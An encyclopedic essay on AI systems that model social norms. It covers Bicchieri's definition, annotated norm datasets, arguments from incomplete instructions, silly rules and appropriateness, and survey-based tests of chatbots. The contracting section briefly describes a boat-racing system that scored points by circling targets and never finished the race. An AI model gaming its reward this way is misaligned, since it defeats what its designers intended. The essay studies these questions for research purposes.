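# Social-Norm Models in AI Systems: Acting Appropriately and the Risk of Encoding Majority Norms

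## What social norms are and what it means to model them

A social norm is a group's informal, shared expectation about how to behave in a situation. People uphold it by approving of those who follow it and disapproving of those who do not. Laughing out loud, for example, is fine at a party but out of place at a funeral. This rule is rarely written down, and a guest who breaks it learns of it from other people's reactions. A social-norm model, or norm model for short, is a computer system that estimates how people would judge an act in a given situation. Interest in these systems has grown because chatbots, assistants and social robots now deal with people in settings where most of the rules are unwritten.

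Researchers disagree about how far to rely on social-norm models. Defenders argue that a system that doesn't account for norms will fail in its dealings with people. Critics reply that the norms in a model are always those of particular people, often a majority or a small number of annotators (people paid to write or label a model's training examples), and that the model then applies those norms to everyone else.

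*Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* (2025) reports the Global Study of Everyday Norms, a survey of 25,422 people in 90 societies. Participants rated how appropriate 15 ordinary behaviours, such as laughing, would be in 10 situations, including a party and a funeral. Each person rated a random subset of the combinations. The ratings differed far more between situations than between societies. So a norm applies to an act in a setting, and whether it is appropriate to laugh can't be judged without knowing the situation.

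### Bicchieri's definition

Mourners keep quiet at funerals, but they also wear coats in winter, and only the silence is a norm. The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri (2006), in *The Rules We Live By*, the opening chapter of *The Grammar of Society*, explains the difference by what people expect of one another. Take a rule R ("do not laugh aloud"), a type of situation S (a funeral) and a population P (the people of one town). R is a social norm in P if a large enough part of P meets two conditions:

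- Each of these people knows that R exists and applies in S.
- Each prefers to follow R in S, on condition that he or she believes two things: that enough of P follow R in S (an empirical expectation), and that enough of P expect him or her to follow it too (a normative expectation). Some people also need to believe that the others may reward or punish them.

The central point of the account is that the preference is conditional. Our mourner stays silent because he believes that the others stay silent and think he ought to. At a wake where everybody was telling funny stories about the dead man, he would laugh with the rest. By contrast, he wears a coat because he is cold, and he would wear it whatever the neighbours did.

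On this account, a norm can exist without anyone following it, since people may know the rule and be ready to follow it but see too few others doing so. Behaviour may also not show whether a norm exists. An observer who attended a hundred funerals and heard no laughter could not tell whether a rule forbade it or nobody found anything funny. To find out, the observer would have to learn what the mourners believed and expected. Anyone who wants to model norms likewise needs more than records of what people do.

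A norm can survive even when most people dislike it. Bicchieri gives the example of women who wear a veil but would rather not, each assuming that the others wear theirs out of conviction. Psychologists use the term pluralistic ignorance for situations like this, in which everyone privately rejects a norm but believes she is the only one who does.

Bicchieri uses "social norm" more narrowly than most, for situations in which self-interest conflicts with a benefit people could share, as when each would gain by cheating but all do better if nobody does. She counts rules of etiquette as conventions, which people follow because it suits them to coordinate. Research on AI doesn't make this distinction. Its usage is closer to that of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition*, where norms are whatever rules a group has for sorting conduct into the appropriate,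 the permitted, the required and the forbidden. Manners count as norms in this wider sense, and so does the rule against laughing at a funeral.

### Law, morality and taste

Laws and social norms are both public and shared, but laws are also codified, and officials enforce them. A mourner who laughs at a funeral may face gossip, a rebuke or coldness from the family, or no consequence at all, since a social norm can exist without enforcement.

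The line between norms and morality is harder to draw. For Bicchieri, a moral rule demands an unconditional commitment, at least in principle. A person who refuses to kill does not first check whether others also refuse, but a person who refuses to laugh at a funeral probably does. She concedes in a footnote that this commitment can fail in practice, since people living among daily violence have come to accept and commit it. She also argues that the difference depends on our attitude to a rule, not on the act it governs. If a widow believes that laughter wrongs the dead, the funeral rule is a moral one for her, even if it is a social norm for another mourner.

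This matters for norm models because their training data mix social norms with moral judgments. *SOCIAL CHEMISTRY 101* (Forbes, Hwang and colleagues, 2020), a large collection of everyday judgments, includes both "It is rude to run a blender at 5am" and "It is unacceptable to injure a person". Annotators were asked to mark which judgments concern morality and which concern social norms, but a model trained on the sentences produces both in the same form. Majority opinion is better evidence about social norms than about morality. Whether running a blender at 5am is rude depends on little more than what the neighbours will put up with, so polling them comes close to settling the question, but a poll about injuring people would show only what people think about it.

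In theory, personal tastes are not social norms, because they make no claim on anyone else. In practice, researchers measure norms by asking individuals, who may report their own tastes instead. Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* that people who rate the appropriateness of an act are mostly reporting their perception of the shared norm, and only secondarily a preference. If so, each rating is an estimate of a common standard, and one person's rating can be more accurate than another's. The argument is convincing for laughing at a funeral. It is weakest under pluralistic ignorance, where a woman who dislikes the veil but thinks all her neighbours approve of it could honestly rate going without it as either appropriate or inappropriate.

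### Two meanings of "descriptive"

The word "norm" causes confusion in this literature because it has two meanings. In social psychology, a descriptive norm is what people commonly do, and an injunctive norm is what they approve of. The two can differ, as when officials routinely take bribes in a country where most people condemn bribery, but they usually agree. Across the 150 combinations in the Global Study of Everyday Norms, how common people thought an act was correlated at 0.84 with how appropriate they thought it was. Most work on norm models uses appropriateness ratings, which concern injunctive norms, as *Appropriateness ratings of everyday behaviors in the United States* (2023) makes explicit.

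AI researchers took the word "descriptive" from ethics instead. Descriptive ethics asks what people judge to be right, and prescriptive ethics asks what is right. When Forbes and colleagues call the blender sentence a descriptive norm, they mean that it records a judgment people make and that they are not issuing it as a command. A psychologist would call the same sentence an injunctive norm, because it concerns approval and not frequency. In the same paper, they also use "descriptive norms" for the cultural pressure that people feel to act in a certain way.

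From here on, "descriptive" is used in a sense borrowed from ethics. A descriptive statement reports what people judge acceptable, as in "Most people in this town disapprove of laughing at a funeral." A prescriptive statement is a claim about what ought to be done, such as "You should not laugh at a funeral." "People seldom laugh at funerals" is only about how often people do something, so it is neither. "It is rude to laugh at a funeral" can be read as either a report or a reproof, and the reader cannot tell which from the wording. Critics have used this ambiguity to argue that a machine that describes norms in such sentences in effect prescribes them.

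### What a norm model estimates

A norm model estimates p(*j* | *s*), the probability of each possible judgment *j* given an act in a situation, *s*. For example, *s* might be laughing out loud at a funeral, and *j* might be "rude" or a number on a scale. Purpose-built models learn these probabilities from labelled examples. The model that Forbes and colleagues trained takes a situation and generates a judgment as a sentence, and Delphi, a later system, returns a short verdict on an act that a user describes. A general language model can do the same if asked the right question.

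In *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, for example, Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026) asked the model to imagine that a number of people from a named society had rated an act on a scale from −2.5 (extremely inappropriate) to +2.5 (extremely appropriate), and to reply with only the average rating. They asked five times for each act in each society and averaged the replies.

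Their prompt names a society, which is necessary because "how people would judge" depends on which people are meant. The full expression is therefore p(*j* | *s*, *g*), where *g* is a group. It also needs a date, because judgments change. Between 2000–2003 and 2023–2024, the average rating of laughing out loud across ten situations and 22 societies fell by 0.19 points on the same scale, though it rose in about two societies in five.

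An estimate of a norm should include more than the average rating, because the average does not show how much people agree. Suppose everyone in one town rates a joke in a eulogy at +0.5, while in the next town half the people rate it at +2.5 and the other half at −1.5. The average is +0.5 in both towns, but a speaker who knew only that number would not expect half of the second town to disapprove.

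### Predicting, steering and advising

People put norm models to three different uses, and much of the later dispute depends on which one they have in mind.

The simplest way to model social norms is to predict people's opinions. For instance, a model might estimate what the people of a town would think of laughter at a funeral. A researcher can check the estimate against a survey and find it useful without sharing the town's opinion. For example, Strimling and colleagues asked language models how Americans would rate, on average, 555 acts in particular situations, and compared the replies with the ratings of 555 Americans.

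A norm model can also steer or filter a system's own conduct. For example, an assistant drafting a eulogy might leave out a joke because it predicts that the mourners would react badly. A survey is not a sufficient test for this use, because the norms for a machine may differ from those for a person. *Cultural Compass* (Cheng, Prabhakaran and colleagues, 2026) separates norms between humans, which a system ought to know about, from norms between a human and an AI, which govern the system's replies. A chatbot should know how people are expected to behave in a restaurant, even though those norms don't apply to it. In conversation, users may expect more deference from it than from a person.

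There is a little evidence that knowing a norm and following it are separate abilities. Cheng and colleagues gave three language models prompts built around norms from many countries, and used another language model to check whether the replies misled the user about a human norm or themselves broke a norm of conversation. When the prompt named the country, Gemini 2 Flash misled users in 16 per cent of cases, down from 22, but it broke conversational norms about as often as before (22 per cent, compared with 23 per cent). GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet showed no such split. No human experts had validated the automatic verdicts, so the result is tentative.

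Advice is the most contentious use. A user writes that she laughed at her grandmother's funeral and asks whether she did wrong. If the system answers "yes, that was rude", it has judged her by the norm. It may be right that most people would have disapproved, but that doesn't settle whether she did anything wrong or whether their disapproval should trouble her. Bicchieri's account allows for this distinction, since a person can know what others expect of her without accepting the expectation as legitimate.

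A strong objection to giving advice based on social norms may not apply to predicting those norms. Correctly predicting that a village disapproves of laughter at funerals wrongs nobody, but advice that favors the village's view over a villager's own may well wrong her.

### Whose norm it is

The group *g* in the formula can obscure many distinctions. Researchers in this field use "the norm" to mean four different things, and a single funeral can involve all four.

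A country's majority norm is the judgment that most of its people hold. Researchers usually treat country as a proxy for culture. Cheng and colleagues do so for practical reasons, while allowing for subcultures and for wider spheres such as "Western culture". Even a country's majority norm is hard to observe. The Global Study used convenience samples in which, on average, 70 per cent of a society's participants were students, so its figure for a country is largely the average opinion of students there.

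A local group's norms may differ from those of the society around it. Bicchieri defines a norm relative to a population, which can be as large as a nation or as small as a few people. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) likewise describes conventions that range in scope from a pair of friends to global culture. In the same country, and perhaps on the same street, one family may bury its dead in silence while another tells jokes at the funeral.

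Some evidence suggests that this matters little for ordinary behaviour. When *Appropriateness ratings of everyday behaviors in the United States* split its American participants by gender, age, education or political ideology, the halves agreed almost perfectly on which of 37 behaviours were more appropriate than others, with correlations between 0.97 and 0.99. But these correlations compare only the ranking and spacing of the ratings, and would be just as high if one half had rated every behaviour a full point lower. The study also averaged the ratings of each behaviour over 15 situations, which could hide differences in particular situations, and it did not compare individual congregations or families.

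The annotator norm is the judgment of the people who labelled the data. The crowd workers behind Social Chemistry wrote down what seemed acceptable to them, and the project covered only English-speaking cultures in North America. Their view of laughing at a funeral may match that of most Americans, but that would have to be checked. A model trained on their sentences reflects their view whether or not most Americans share it.

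Finally, a developer may choose a rule itself, such as instructing its assistant never to joke with anyone who mentions a death. This rule is more like a regulation than a social norm in Bicchieri's sense, because someone wrote it down and it applies regardless of what people expect. It may match the majority norm in some country, or no population's norm.

Users seldom say which of these they want. A system then falls back on a default norm, the one it follows when no group is specified, and this default can be hard to match to any real population. Eriksson and colleagues asked four language models to rate the same acts without naming a society. Three models gave answers closest to their own answers for the United States, and for the fourth the United States came second. But when the researchers compared the default answers with people's survey responses from 90 societies, the United States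 ranked only between 4th and 24th in similarity. The defaults were closer to the models' descriptions of American norms than to the norms Americans reported.

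## The case for giving AI systems a model of social norms

Defenders of norm models make four arguments against giving an AI system only its instructions and leaving manners to people. The arguments rest on different premises and do not all support the same norms.

### People rely on expectations they never state

*A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* quotes a story by the philosopher Peter Railton. Martha, stranded overnight in Dallas, stays with an old friend from college. Looking for something to read in bed, she passes over the friend's diaries and picks a dull book of short stories. In the morning she gets up first and makes herself breakfast from the friend's refrigerator. Nobody has told her that she may take the food but not read the diaries. If she had been stranded in Tokyo, where a former exchange student she knew well now lives,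 she would have hesitated even to phone him. She would not have known whether he would find a call rude or feel slighted if she didn't call.

A household robot would need to know what Martha knows in Dallas. The argument from interaction runs as follows:

1. People who deal with one another rely on expectations that they do not state.
2. They bring the same expectations to their dealings with AI systems.
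3. A system that cannot predict these expectations will often violate them.
4. People respond to violations by withdrawing their trust or cooperation.
5. So a system without a model of norms will fail in its dealings with people.

The first and third premises are hard to dispute. Forbes and colleagues give the example "Punching a friend who stole from me". To understand it, a listener has to supply at least four rules: that it is unacceptable to injure a person, that people should not steal, that it is bad to betray a friend, and that it is OK to want revenge. An assistant that knew none of these rules could parse the sentence but would have no idea why the user had brought it up.

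The fourth premise is an empirical claim, and the papers that spread it offer little evidence. Forbes and colleagues wrote in 2020 that a failure to account for social norms "could significantly hinder AI systems' ability to interact with humans", citing a single work. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues opened one draft of the abstract for *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, the paper on Delphi, with almost the same sentence, but with "moral norms" in place of "social norms". The July 2022 abstract omits the sentence, but the body of the paper still cites the same work when it calls for research on moral reasoning in machines that deal with people.

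In *Integrating social power into the decision-making of cognitive agents*, Pereira, Prada and Santos (2016) gave virtual characters a model of social power, based on psychologists' accounts of where one person's power over another comes from, and used it to drive the characters' behaviour in an interactive virtual world. They then asked users how they perceived the characters, and concluded that the model helps to create "believable and interesting scenarios". They mention neither social norms nor failed interactions in their abstract. At most, the study supports a related claim, that characters are more convincing when they take account of who has power over whom, so the fourth premise needs support from elsewhere.

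### Instructions always leave gaps

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) gives a better-developed argument, which compares a machine's instructions to a contract. An employer with perfect foresight would write a complete contract, which would set the worker's reward for every action in every possible state of the world. Real employers cannot do this because they fail to think of some cases, find others too expensive to write down, and leave out others because no court could verify what happened. For example, a promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas on Tuesday for $200 looks complete, but it does not cover the case where a hurricane destroys the crop.

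Designers of AI systems face the same problem when they write a reward function, which scores a learning system's actions. OpenAI once rewarded a system for the points it earned in a boat-racing game. The system learned to score well by circling around the targets and never finished the race. Adding more terms to the reward does not always help, because a strong reward for what is easy to measure draws effort away from everything else. Economists make the same point about teachers, who will teach to the test if they are paid by their pupils' test scores. A self-driving car with a strong reward for speed will likewise have less incentive to make room for other drivers.

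Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield base their answer on an example from other researchers. A robot learns to carry boxes across an empty room. Later, a vase appears in its path, and the robot knocks it over because its reward depends only on boxes. A human worker whose contract also mentions only boxes would walk around the vase. She knows that the contract has implied terms, and that if she breaks the vase, she may have to pay for it, lose her job, or feel ashamed.

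The argument, then, has three premises. Every instruction leaves gaps; people fill the gaps in one another's instructions by predicting what their community would condemn; and a machine's instructions have gaps of the same kind. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that a machine needs the ability to make the same predictions, and that it should count predicted condemnation as a loss. They put this in words, but the notation of the previous section can express it too. Where *s* is an act in a situation and *g* is the community, the robot would choose the act with the highest value of

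*r*(*s*) − λ · p(wrong | *s*, *g*),

where *r* is the reward its designers wrote and λ is the weight it gives to the community's judgment. Suppose that the path through the vase earns one point more than the detour, that λ is 10, and that the robot puts the probability of condemnation at 0.9. Breaking the vase then costs 9 points and the robot takes the detour. If the boxes hold medical equipment that injured people urgently need, the probability might fall to 0.05. The cost is then only half a point, and the robot goes straight ahead.

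But if the patients hold the vase sacred and believe that breaking it will anger the gods, the probability rises again. Because of cases like this, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield want machines that can read the norms of whatever community they are in. They do not want designers to embed a particular community's norms in a machine, a task they consider as impossible as writing a complete contract.

The premise that instructions leave gaps has held up well. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) extends it to language models, for which a complete contract would have to define a reward for every possible pair of prompt and reply. Anthropic concedes in its 2026 constitution for its Claude models, quoted in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026), that rules "fail to anticipate every situation". But Anthropic relies on the model's own judgment to fill the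 gaps, and a machine could also stop and ask. Something has to fill the gaps, then, but it need not be social norms. The best reason for choosing norms is that people who give instructions already count on them. For example, an employer doesn't mention vases because she assumes any worker will know not to break them.

*A theory of appropriateness* raises the possibility that the problem of incomplete instructions is already largely solved. Researchers once worried about a cleaning robot that could not tell a sweet wrapper, which it should throw away, from a mobile phone, which it should put aside for its owner. A language model can tell them apart, and a user can instruct it to behave as a human janitor would. If so, incomplete instructions are no longer a reason to build a norm model, because a capable language model already is one. It is still an open question which community's norms the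 model applies when its instructions don't cover a situation.

### Following rules that have no point

Some norms have an obvious use, but it is less clear why an AI system should model a dress code. In *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield (2018) call a rule important if one person's compliance directly benefits somebody else, and silly if it has no direct material effect on anyone. They don't mean "silly" as an insult, since such rules can matter a great deal to the people who follow them.

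Their main example is the Awá, hunter-gatherers in Brazil. Awá men spend four or more hours a day making and repairing arrows. They use only dark feathers and keep the arrows warm in smoke. Ethnographers counted 402 arrows on nine foraging trips. The hunters used nine of them and shot most of their game with a shotgun. One man makes longer arrows with brightly coloured feathers. The others mock him, and he does not socialise with the rest of the village. A machine that watched the Awá and copied only what makes an arrow fly would leave out the smoke and the dark feathers, and so break their norms.

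Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue that silly rules are useful because they give people more chances to learn whether their group still enforces its important rules. Their supporting model uses groups of 100 members. A share θ of them are punishers, who always act against rule-breakers, and the rest never do. At each step, the simulation pairs members at random, making one a potential victim and the other a bystander. An outsider then obeys the rule if the bystander is a punisher and breaks it otherwise.

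If the rule is important, the victim gains 1 when the outsider obeys and loses 1 when he doesn't. The interaction is therefore worth θ − (1 − θ) = 2θ − 1 on average, where θ is the share of members who are punishers. Ignoring any loss from punishing, membership is worthwhile only if more than half the members are punishers. If the rule is silly, the victim neither gains nor loses. Punishers lose a small amount in every interaction to signal that they are punishers. Any member may leave permanently and receive nothing from then on.

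Members do not know θ, so each estimates it as α/(α + β), where α and β are the numbers of punishers and non-punishers seen so far, plus starting values that represent earlier experience. An interaction under a silly rule adds to these counts without putting the victim at risk. In the model, such interactions add to the important ones rather than replacing them. If silly rules govern a share *d* of all interactions, a member sees 1/(1 − *d*) interactions in total for every important one, or ten when *d* is 0.9.

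When signalling is free, silly rules can only help. As *d* approaches 1, a member gains almost nothing from being told the true θ, because she can learn it safely by herself. To prove this, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues consider a member who takes part in 1/√(1 − *d*) interactions and then decides whether to stay. As *d* rises, she learns more at less risk, because she sees more interactions but can expect fewer important ones. At *d* = 0.99 she sees 10 interactions and can expect 0.1 of them to be important, while at *d* = 0.9999 she sees 100 and can expect 0.01.

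When signalling has a cost, silly rules help only if members are unsure of one another. The researchers simulated 1,000 groups in each of three conditions:

- **Confident members.** θ was 0.6, and members began with α = 30 and β = 20. They already had good evidence that membership paid, so the extra signalling was a waste. Groups with more silly rules shrank and collapsed more often.
- **Shaken members.** θ was still 0.6, but members began with α = 1.2 and β = 0.8. Their first estimate was also 0.6, but a single non-punisher would now pull it down to 0.4, whereas a confident member's estimate would slip only to 0.59. With cheap signalling, about 75 per cent of the groups with *d* = 0.9 survived for 250 time steps, with 50 members on average. In groups with fewer silly rules, even the survivors lost most of their members.
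- **A real decline.** Members were again unsure, but θ was now 0.4, so they did better to leave. Groups with many silly rules broke up sooner, which in this case was the better outcome.

A follow-up, *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (2020), explored the idea in simulations where agents learn by trial and error.

The argument so far doesn't establish what a machine should do. That requires the further premise that machines living among people affect what people can learn from one another's conduct. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues leave this as an open question. They ask whether many machines that ignore silly rules, such as self-driving cars among human drivers, would weaken a group in the same way as having fewer silly rules. Their model suggests that a machine that quietly complied with every silly rule would give members no information, because members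 learn from a bystander's readiness to punish. To be useful, the machine would have to help enforce the rules, for instance by mocking the man with the bright feathers. This goes well beyond acting appropriately, and the researchers wonder whether enforcement by robots would harden arbitrary norms and change what they mean.

The model more firmly supports the conclusion that distinguishing silly rules from important ones would help a machine predict norms. Silly rules can vary from place to place for no reason, while important rules tend to vary only when something causes them to. A machine that ignored this difference would predict that one village's dress code also applies in the next village. If it could not follow every rule at once, it would also be as likely to break an important rule as a silly one.

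Present AI systems probably cannot learn arbitrary rules on the spot. In *Reading the Room*, Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) placed a small language model as a newcomer among two others that were debating difficult exam questions. The other two followed an invented norm, such as writing "brimble" in place of "because", and replied only "No response" whenever the newcomer broke it. Learning the norm would have benefited the newcomer greatly, since it answered more accurately with the others' help. But with only a record of past debates to learn from, it mostly failed, even when the researchers used a frontier model, and its accuracy stayed below 30 per cent. It did much better with an added component that inferred the norm and edited its messages, though the results varied widely between kinds of norm.

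The newcomer also copied individual members' private habits, such as using the made-up word "velmish", along with the norm that the community enforced. The researchers then capped its replies at 200 words and gave the other members habits that used up many words, such as writing a sonnet before answering. The newcomer still copied them, and both its accuracy and its compliance with the community's norm fell, by more than half with the model that had done best. Young children also copy pointless actions, but they do so less when copying has a downside for them.

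### Doing what someone like me would do

The silly-rules model assumes that people calculate whether being in a group benefits them and stay only as long as it does. In *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality*, the sequel to *A theory of appropriateness*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2026) doubt that people usually decide this way. On their account, a person deciding how to act answers three questions, usually without noticing: What kind of situation is this? What kind of person am I? What does a person like me do in a situation like this?

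They model the process as pattern completion, which is also how a language model continues a text. Suppose Alice sees an apple and a banana. If her memory includes the facts that she is hungry and likes apples, the most likely continuation is that she eats the apple. If she also remembers that her friend Bob asked her to save the apple for him, she eats the banana. A remembered rule against eating apples would have a similar effect, but in many more situations. The model doesn't assign a value to either fruit in any of these cases.

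Leibo and colleagues distinguish explicit norms, which people can state as rules, from implicit norms, which people follow and enforce but can't put precisely into words. How close to stand to somebody in conversation is an implicit norm. Implicit norms are perhaps the best reason to use a learned model of norms instead of a rulebook, which can include only the norms people can state.

The argument from appropriateness starts from the premise that people judge an AI system's conduct by standards that depend on the situation, the system's role and the culture. Many of these standards are unwritten, and some change quickly. In one experiment that Leibo and colleagues cite, a minority with a different convention won everyone over once it reached about 25 per cent of the group. A second premise is that language models, because they are trained on human writing, can already predict what a given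 kind of person would do in a given situation. The conclusion is that designers should have a system act as its role in a particular community requires, rather than look for one set of values to suit everybody.

*A theory of appropriateness* illustrates this with two apps that run on the same language model, one labelled "Tech Support" and the other "Comedy Writing Assistant". Both could tell the same joke, but it would be appropriate only in the comedy app. A user who opens that app has accepted its norms and cannot reasonably complain that it is not serious. The paper warns that a single standard for all apps and communities would produce a "lowest common denominator" model, meant to please everyone but pleasing nobody. It describes chatbots that always talk like customer-service representatives as tending towards this.

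This advice rests on a view of politics. *A theory of appropriateness* argues that there may be no goals that people share, or would share if they thought for long enough. People continue to disagree about fundamental values, and they can live together because norms and institutions keep their conflicts within bounds. Many researchers think of alignment as the search for shared goals, but a machine that served a supposedly shared goal would in practice impose some people's values on the rest.

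Leibo and colleagues acknowledge that theories in which people maximise reward can explain many of the same facts as their own theory, which they prefer mainly because it is simpler. But the advice to designers doesn't depend on which theory is right. A reader who thinks that people maximise reward, as they do in the silly-rules model, can still want a comedy assistant to be funny.

A more serious problem is that appropriate behaviour can be wrong, as *A theory of appropriateness* itself stresses. People once considered slavery appropriate. In offices today, colleagues ask women more often than men to take on thankless tasks, and women more often agree. A system that assigned such tasks only by predicting what a person would do in its place might well give the next one to a woman too.

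### What a broken norm costs

If the interaction argument is right, people should trust or cooperate with a machine less after it breaks a norm. A direct test would have a robot or chatbot follow a norm with one group of people and break it with another, then compare how the two groups treated it. Three studies provide less direct evidence.

In *How is Believability of Virtual Agent Related to Warmth, Competence, Personification*, people found a virtual character more believable when its emotions suited the situation. The more believable they found it, the warmer and more competent they tended to think it was. People look for both qualities in someone they trust, so the result is consistent with the case for giving AI systems a model of social norms. But a character can be believable without being trusted, and the study also found that people do not necessarily treat a believable character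 as they would a person.

The experiment by Wynn and colleagues measures cooperation. Newcomers that more often followed the norm got more help and answered more questions correctly. But the community consisted of language models that the researchers had set up to refuse help to anyone who broke the norm. The experiment therefore shows how exclusion harms a newcomer, but not whether people would exclude a machine for breaking the same norm.

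*Cultural Compass* measures how often chatbots break norms in open-ended conversation. For example, one norm is that a guest in Egypt should leave a little food on the plate to show appreciation, so a chatbot that told the guest to finish everything would violate it. Cheng and colleagues generated 40 prompts for each norm in their collection. They combined four kinds of request, such as asking for a recommendation, with five scenarios, and wrote each combination in two versions, one that named the country and one that did not. In some scenarios the user challenged the norm or tempted the chatbot to break it, and in one the norm was irrelevant. One language model picked out the norms that applied to each prompt, and another judged the replies.

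Gemini 2 Flash violated norms in 16 to 23 per cent of cases, GPT-4o in 11 to 15 per cent and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 4 to 7 per cent, depending on the type of norm and whether the prompt named the country. Claude misled users about human norms more often when the prompt named the country (7 per cent of cases) than when it did not (4 per cent). All three models did better on Western countries such as Sweden and the United States than on China or South Korea. The researchers collected one reply per prompt in May and June 2025, and newer models have since replaced the ones they tested. Many of the prompts invited a violation, so the rates are not estimates of how often users encounter one in ordinary use.

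These figures complicate the interaction argument. None of the three models had a purpose-built norm component, but they followed the norms in most cases, so the norm-blind system described in the argument no longer fairly represents a typical chatbot. Also, if users lost trust in a chatbot after every violation, one that violated a norm in a fifth of test conversations would be almost unusable. Presumably most violations are minor, or people forgive machines for things they would resent in one another.

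### Different norms for machines

There is some evidence that people apply different norms to machines than to each other. Cheng and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people relaxed norms such as reciprocity when dealing with an AI system. For example, people expect someone who asks a neighbour for help every day to offer some in return, but they don't expect this of a chatbot's user. Cheng and colleagues also cite a study which found that expectations of AI vary between cultures.

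Other norms seem to apply to people and machines alike. Cheng and colleagues give the example of a Canadian norm against raising someone's wealth, relationships or politics uninvited, which a chatbot can break just as a person can. In many cases it is unclear what people expect of a machine. *A theory of appropriateness* points out that a man may joke about his own father's faults, but a friend who agrees too heartily gives offence. When a user complains about her father to a chatbot, it is hard to say whether the chatbot is in the friend's position. Existing datasets seldom settle such questions, because they mostly record norms between people. Cheng and colleagues also expect that which norms apply to AI systems will change as the systems become able to do more.

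This weakens the second premise of the interaction argument, that people bring the same expectations to machines as to one another. It matters much less for the argument from incomplete instructions, since the owner of a vase wants it unbroken no matter who or what is carrying the boxes. For the argument from appropriateness, it means that the question of what "a person such as I" would do has no answer for a chatbot until somebody gives it a role. *A theory of appropriateness* accepts that a company's chatbot should behave like a company representative, and objects only if the chatbot can play no other role.

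In the expression p(*j* | *s*, *g*), the act *s* has to include who is acting, because a town may judge a robot's joke at a funeral differently from a person's.

### Local norms or majority norms

Suppose that an assistant drafts a eulogy for a family that tells jokes at funerals, in a town where most families hold solemn, silent ones. The argument from incomplete instructions favours including jokes, because the family gave the instruction and the implied terms are the ones it takes for granted. The argument from appropriateness supports the same choice, because it is explicitly based on what suits the setting rather than on a single standard. The silly-rules argument depends most on local norms, because silly rules help members learn whether their own group enforces its rules, and they would learn little about that from a nationwide convention about arrows or eulogies.

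The interaction argument also favours local norms, but whose norms count depends on who is present. If half the town is coming to the funeral, the town's expectations count too. This is the only one of the four arguments that gives majority norms a role of their own. An assistant that knows nothing about a family has to guess what it wants, and if 80 per cent of the families it serves want a solemn eulogy, a solemn draft is the most likely to suit. The relevant majority is among the people the assistant serves, who may differ from the country's population, and the assistant should follow the family's wishes instead as soon as it knows them.

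When an assistant has to guess, following the majority norm is not always the best choice, because some mistakes do more harm than others. Suppose that 30 per cent of families want a solemn eulogy and the rest want jokes, but an unwanted joke hurts four times as much as unwanted solemnity. The expected harm is 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 for joking and 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 for solemnity, so the assistant should write a solemn draft.

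So the case for norm models rests mainly on following local norms, which is the harder ability to build. If a local norm is absent from the training data, the system has to learn it from the people around it, and the newcomers in Wynn and colleagues' experiment did this badly. A system that can't recognize the norms of the family it is dealing with falls back on its default norm.

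## How norm models are built and used

Until about 2024, researchers built norm models by collecting everyday situations, paying annotators to judge the conduct in them, and training a language model to predict the judgments. Developers now mostly rely on general language models, which learn norms as part of their general training. The older method is still worth studying step by step because each one leaves a record of where a model's norms come from.

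### Turning situations into rules

For Social Chemistry, Forbes and colleagues gathered 104,000 one-sentence situations. About 62,000 were titles of posts on two Reddit forums, one where people confess things and one where they ask whether they behaved badly. Readers of the second forum vote on who was in the wrong, but the researchers did not use the votes. Another 30,000 situations came from a collection of short stories, and 12,000 were headlines from the advice column Dear Abby.

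Annotators read each situation and wrote one to five rules of thumb that it brought to mind. They were told to explain the basics of acceptable conduct as they would to a five-year-old. Each rule had to combine a judgment with an action and make sense on its own. It also had to apply beyond that situation, so a rule about sharing macaroni cheese with a younger brother would have been too narrow. The annotators produced 292,000 rules, averaging ten words each.

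The annotators then described the rules by 12 attributes. Some attributes tie a rule to its situation, such as which person should heed it. Others record how good or bad the action is, whether it is legal, and which moral concern it touches, such as fairness or loyalty. Two attributes bear directly on the dispute over majority norms. Anticipated agreement is the annotator's guess at how many people would agree with the rule, and cultural pressure is how strongly people feel pushed towards the action or away from it. Both values are estimates rather than survey results, and for most rules they come from a single annotator.

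The previous section's example, "Punching a friend who stole from me", illustrates the result. The rules against injuring people and permitting the desire for revenge apply to the narrator, while those against stealing and betrayal apply to the friend. The narrator's two rules are in tension, though a person could follow both by wanting revenge without taking it. The dataset includes neither a ranking of the rules nor an overall judgment of the punch.

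To model this, let *s* be the situation, *r* a rule, *a* the action it judges, and *b*ᵣ and *b*ₐ the attributes of the rule and the action. Forbes and colleagues split the probability of a full annotation into two factors:

p(*r*, *a*, *b*ᵣ, *b*ₐ | *s*) = p(*r*, *b*ᵣ | *s*) × p(*a*, *b*ₐ | *r*, *b*ᵣ, *s*)

The first factor predicts a rule and its attributes from the situation alone. The second is easy because the rule already contains the action, so the researchers replaced it with the harder task of predicting the action without being given the rule. They wrote each annotation as a string of text, with a special symbol for every attribute value, and trained language models to continue the string. By rearranging the parts of the string, they also trained the models to write a rule with specified attributes, which corresponds to p(*r* | *s*, *b*ᵣ). For example, given the punch and a request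 for a rule about loyalty addressed to the friend, a model should write something like "It is bad to betray a friend."

Human raters found the models' rules relevant, giving the best model about 2.8 on a scale from 1 to 3, compared with 1.2 for rules picked at random. The models were much worse at distinguishing widely shared rules from fringe ones. When the researchers asked for a rule with a particular level of anticipated agreement, no trained model scored above 0.40 out of 1, and the random rules scored 0.41. A model could therefore produce a sensible-sounding norm without reliably indicating how many people hold it.

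### Turning rules into verdicts

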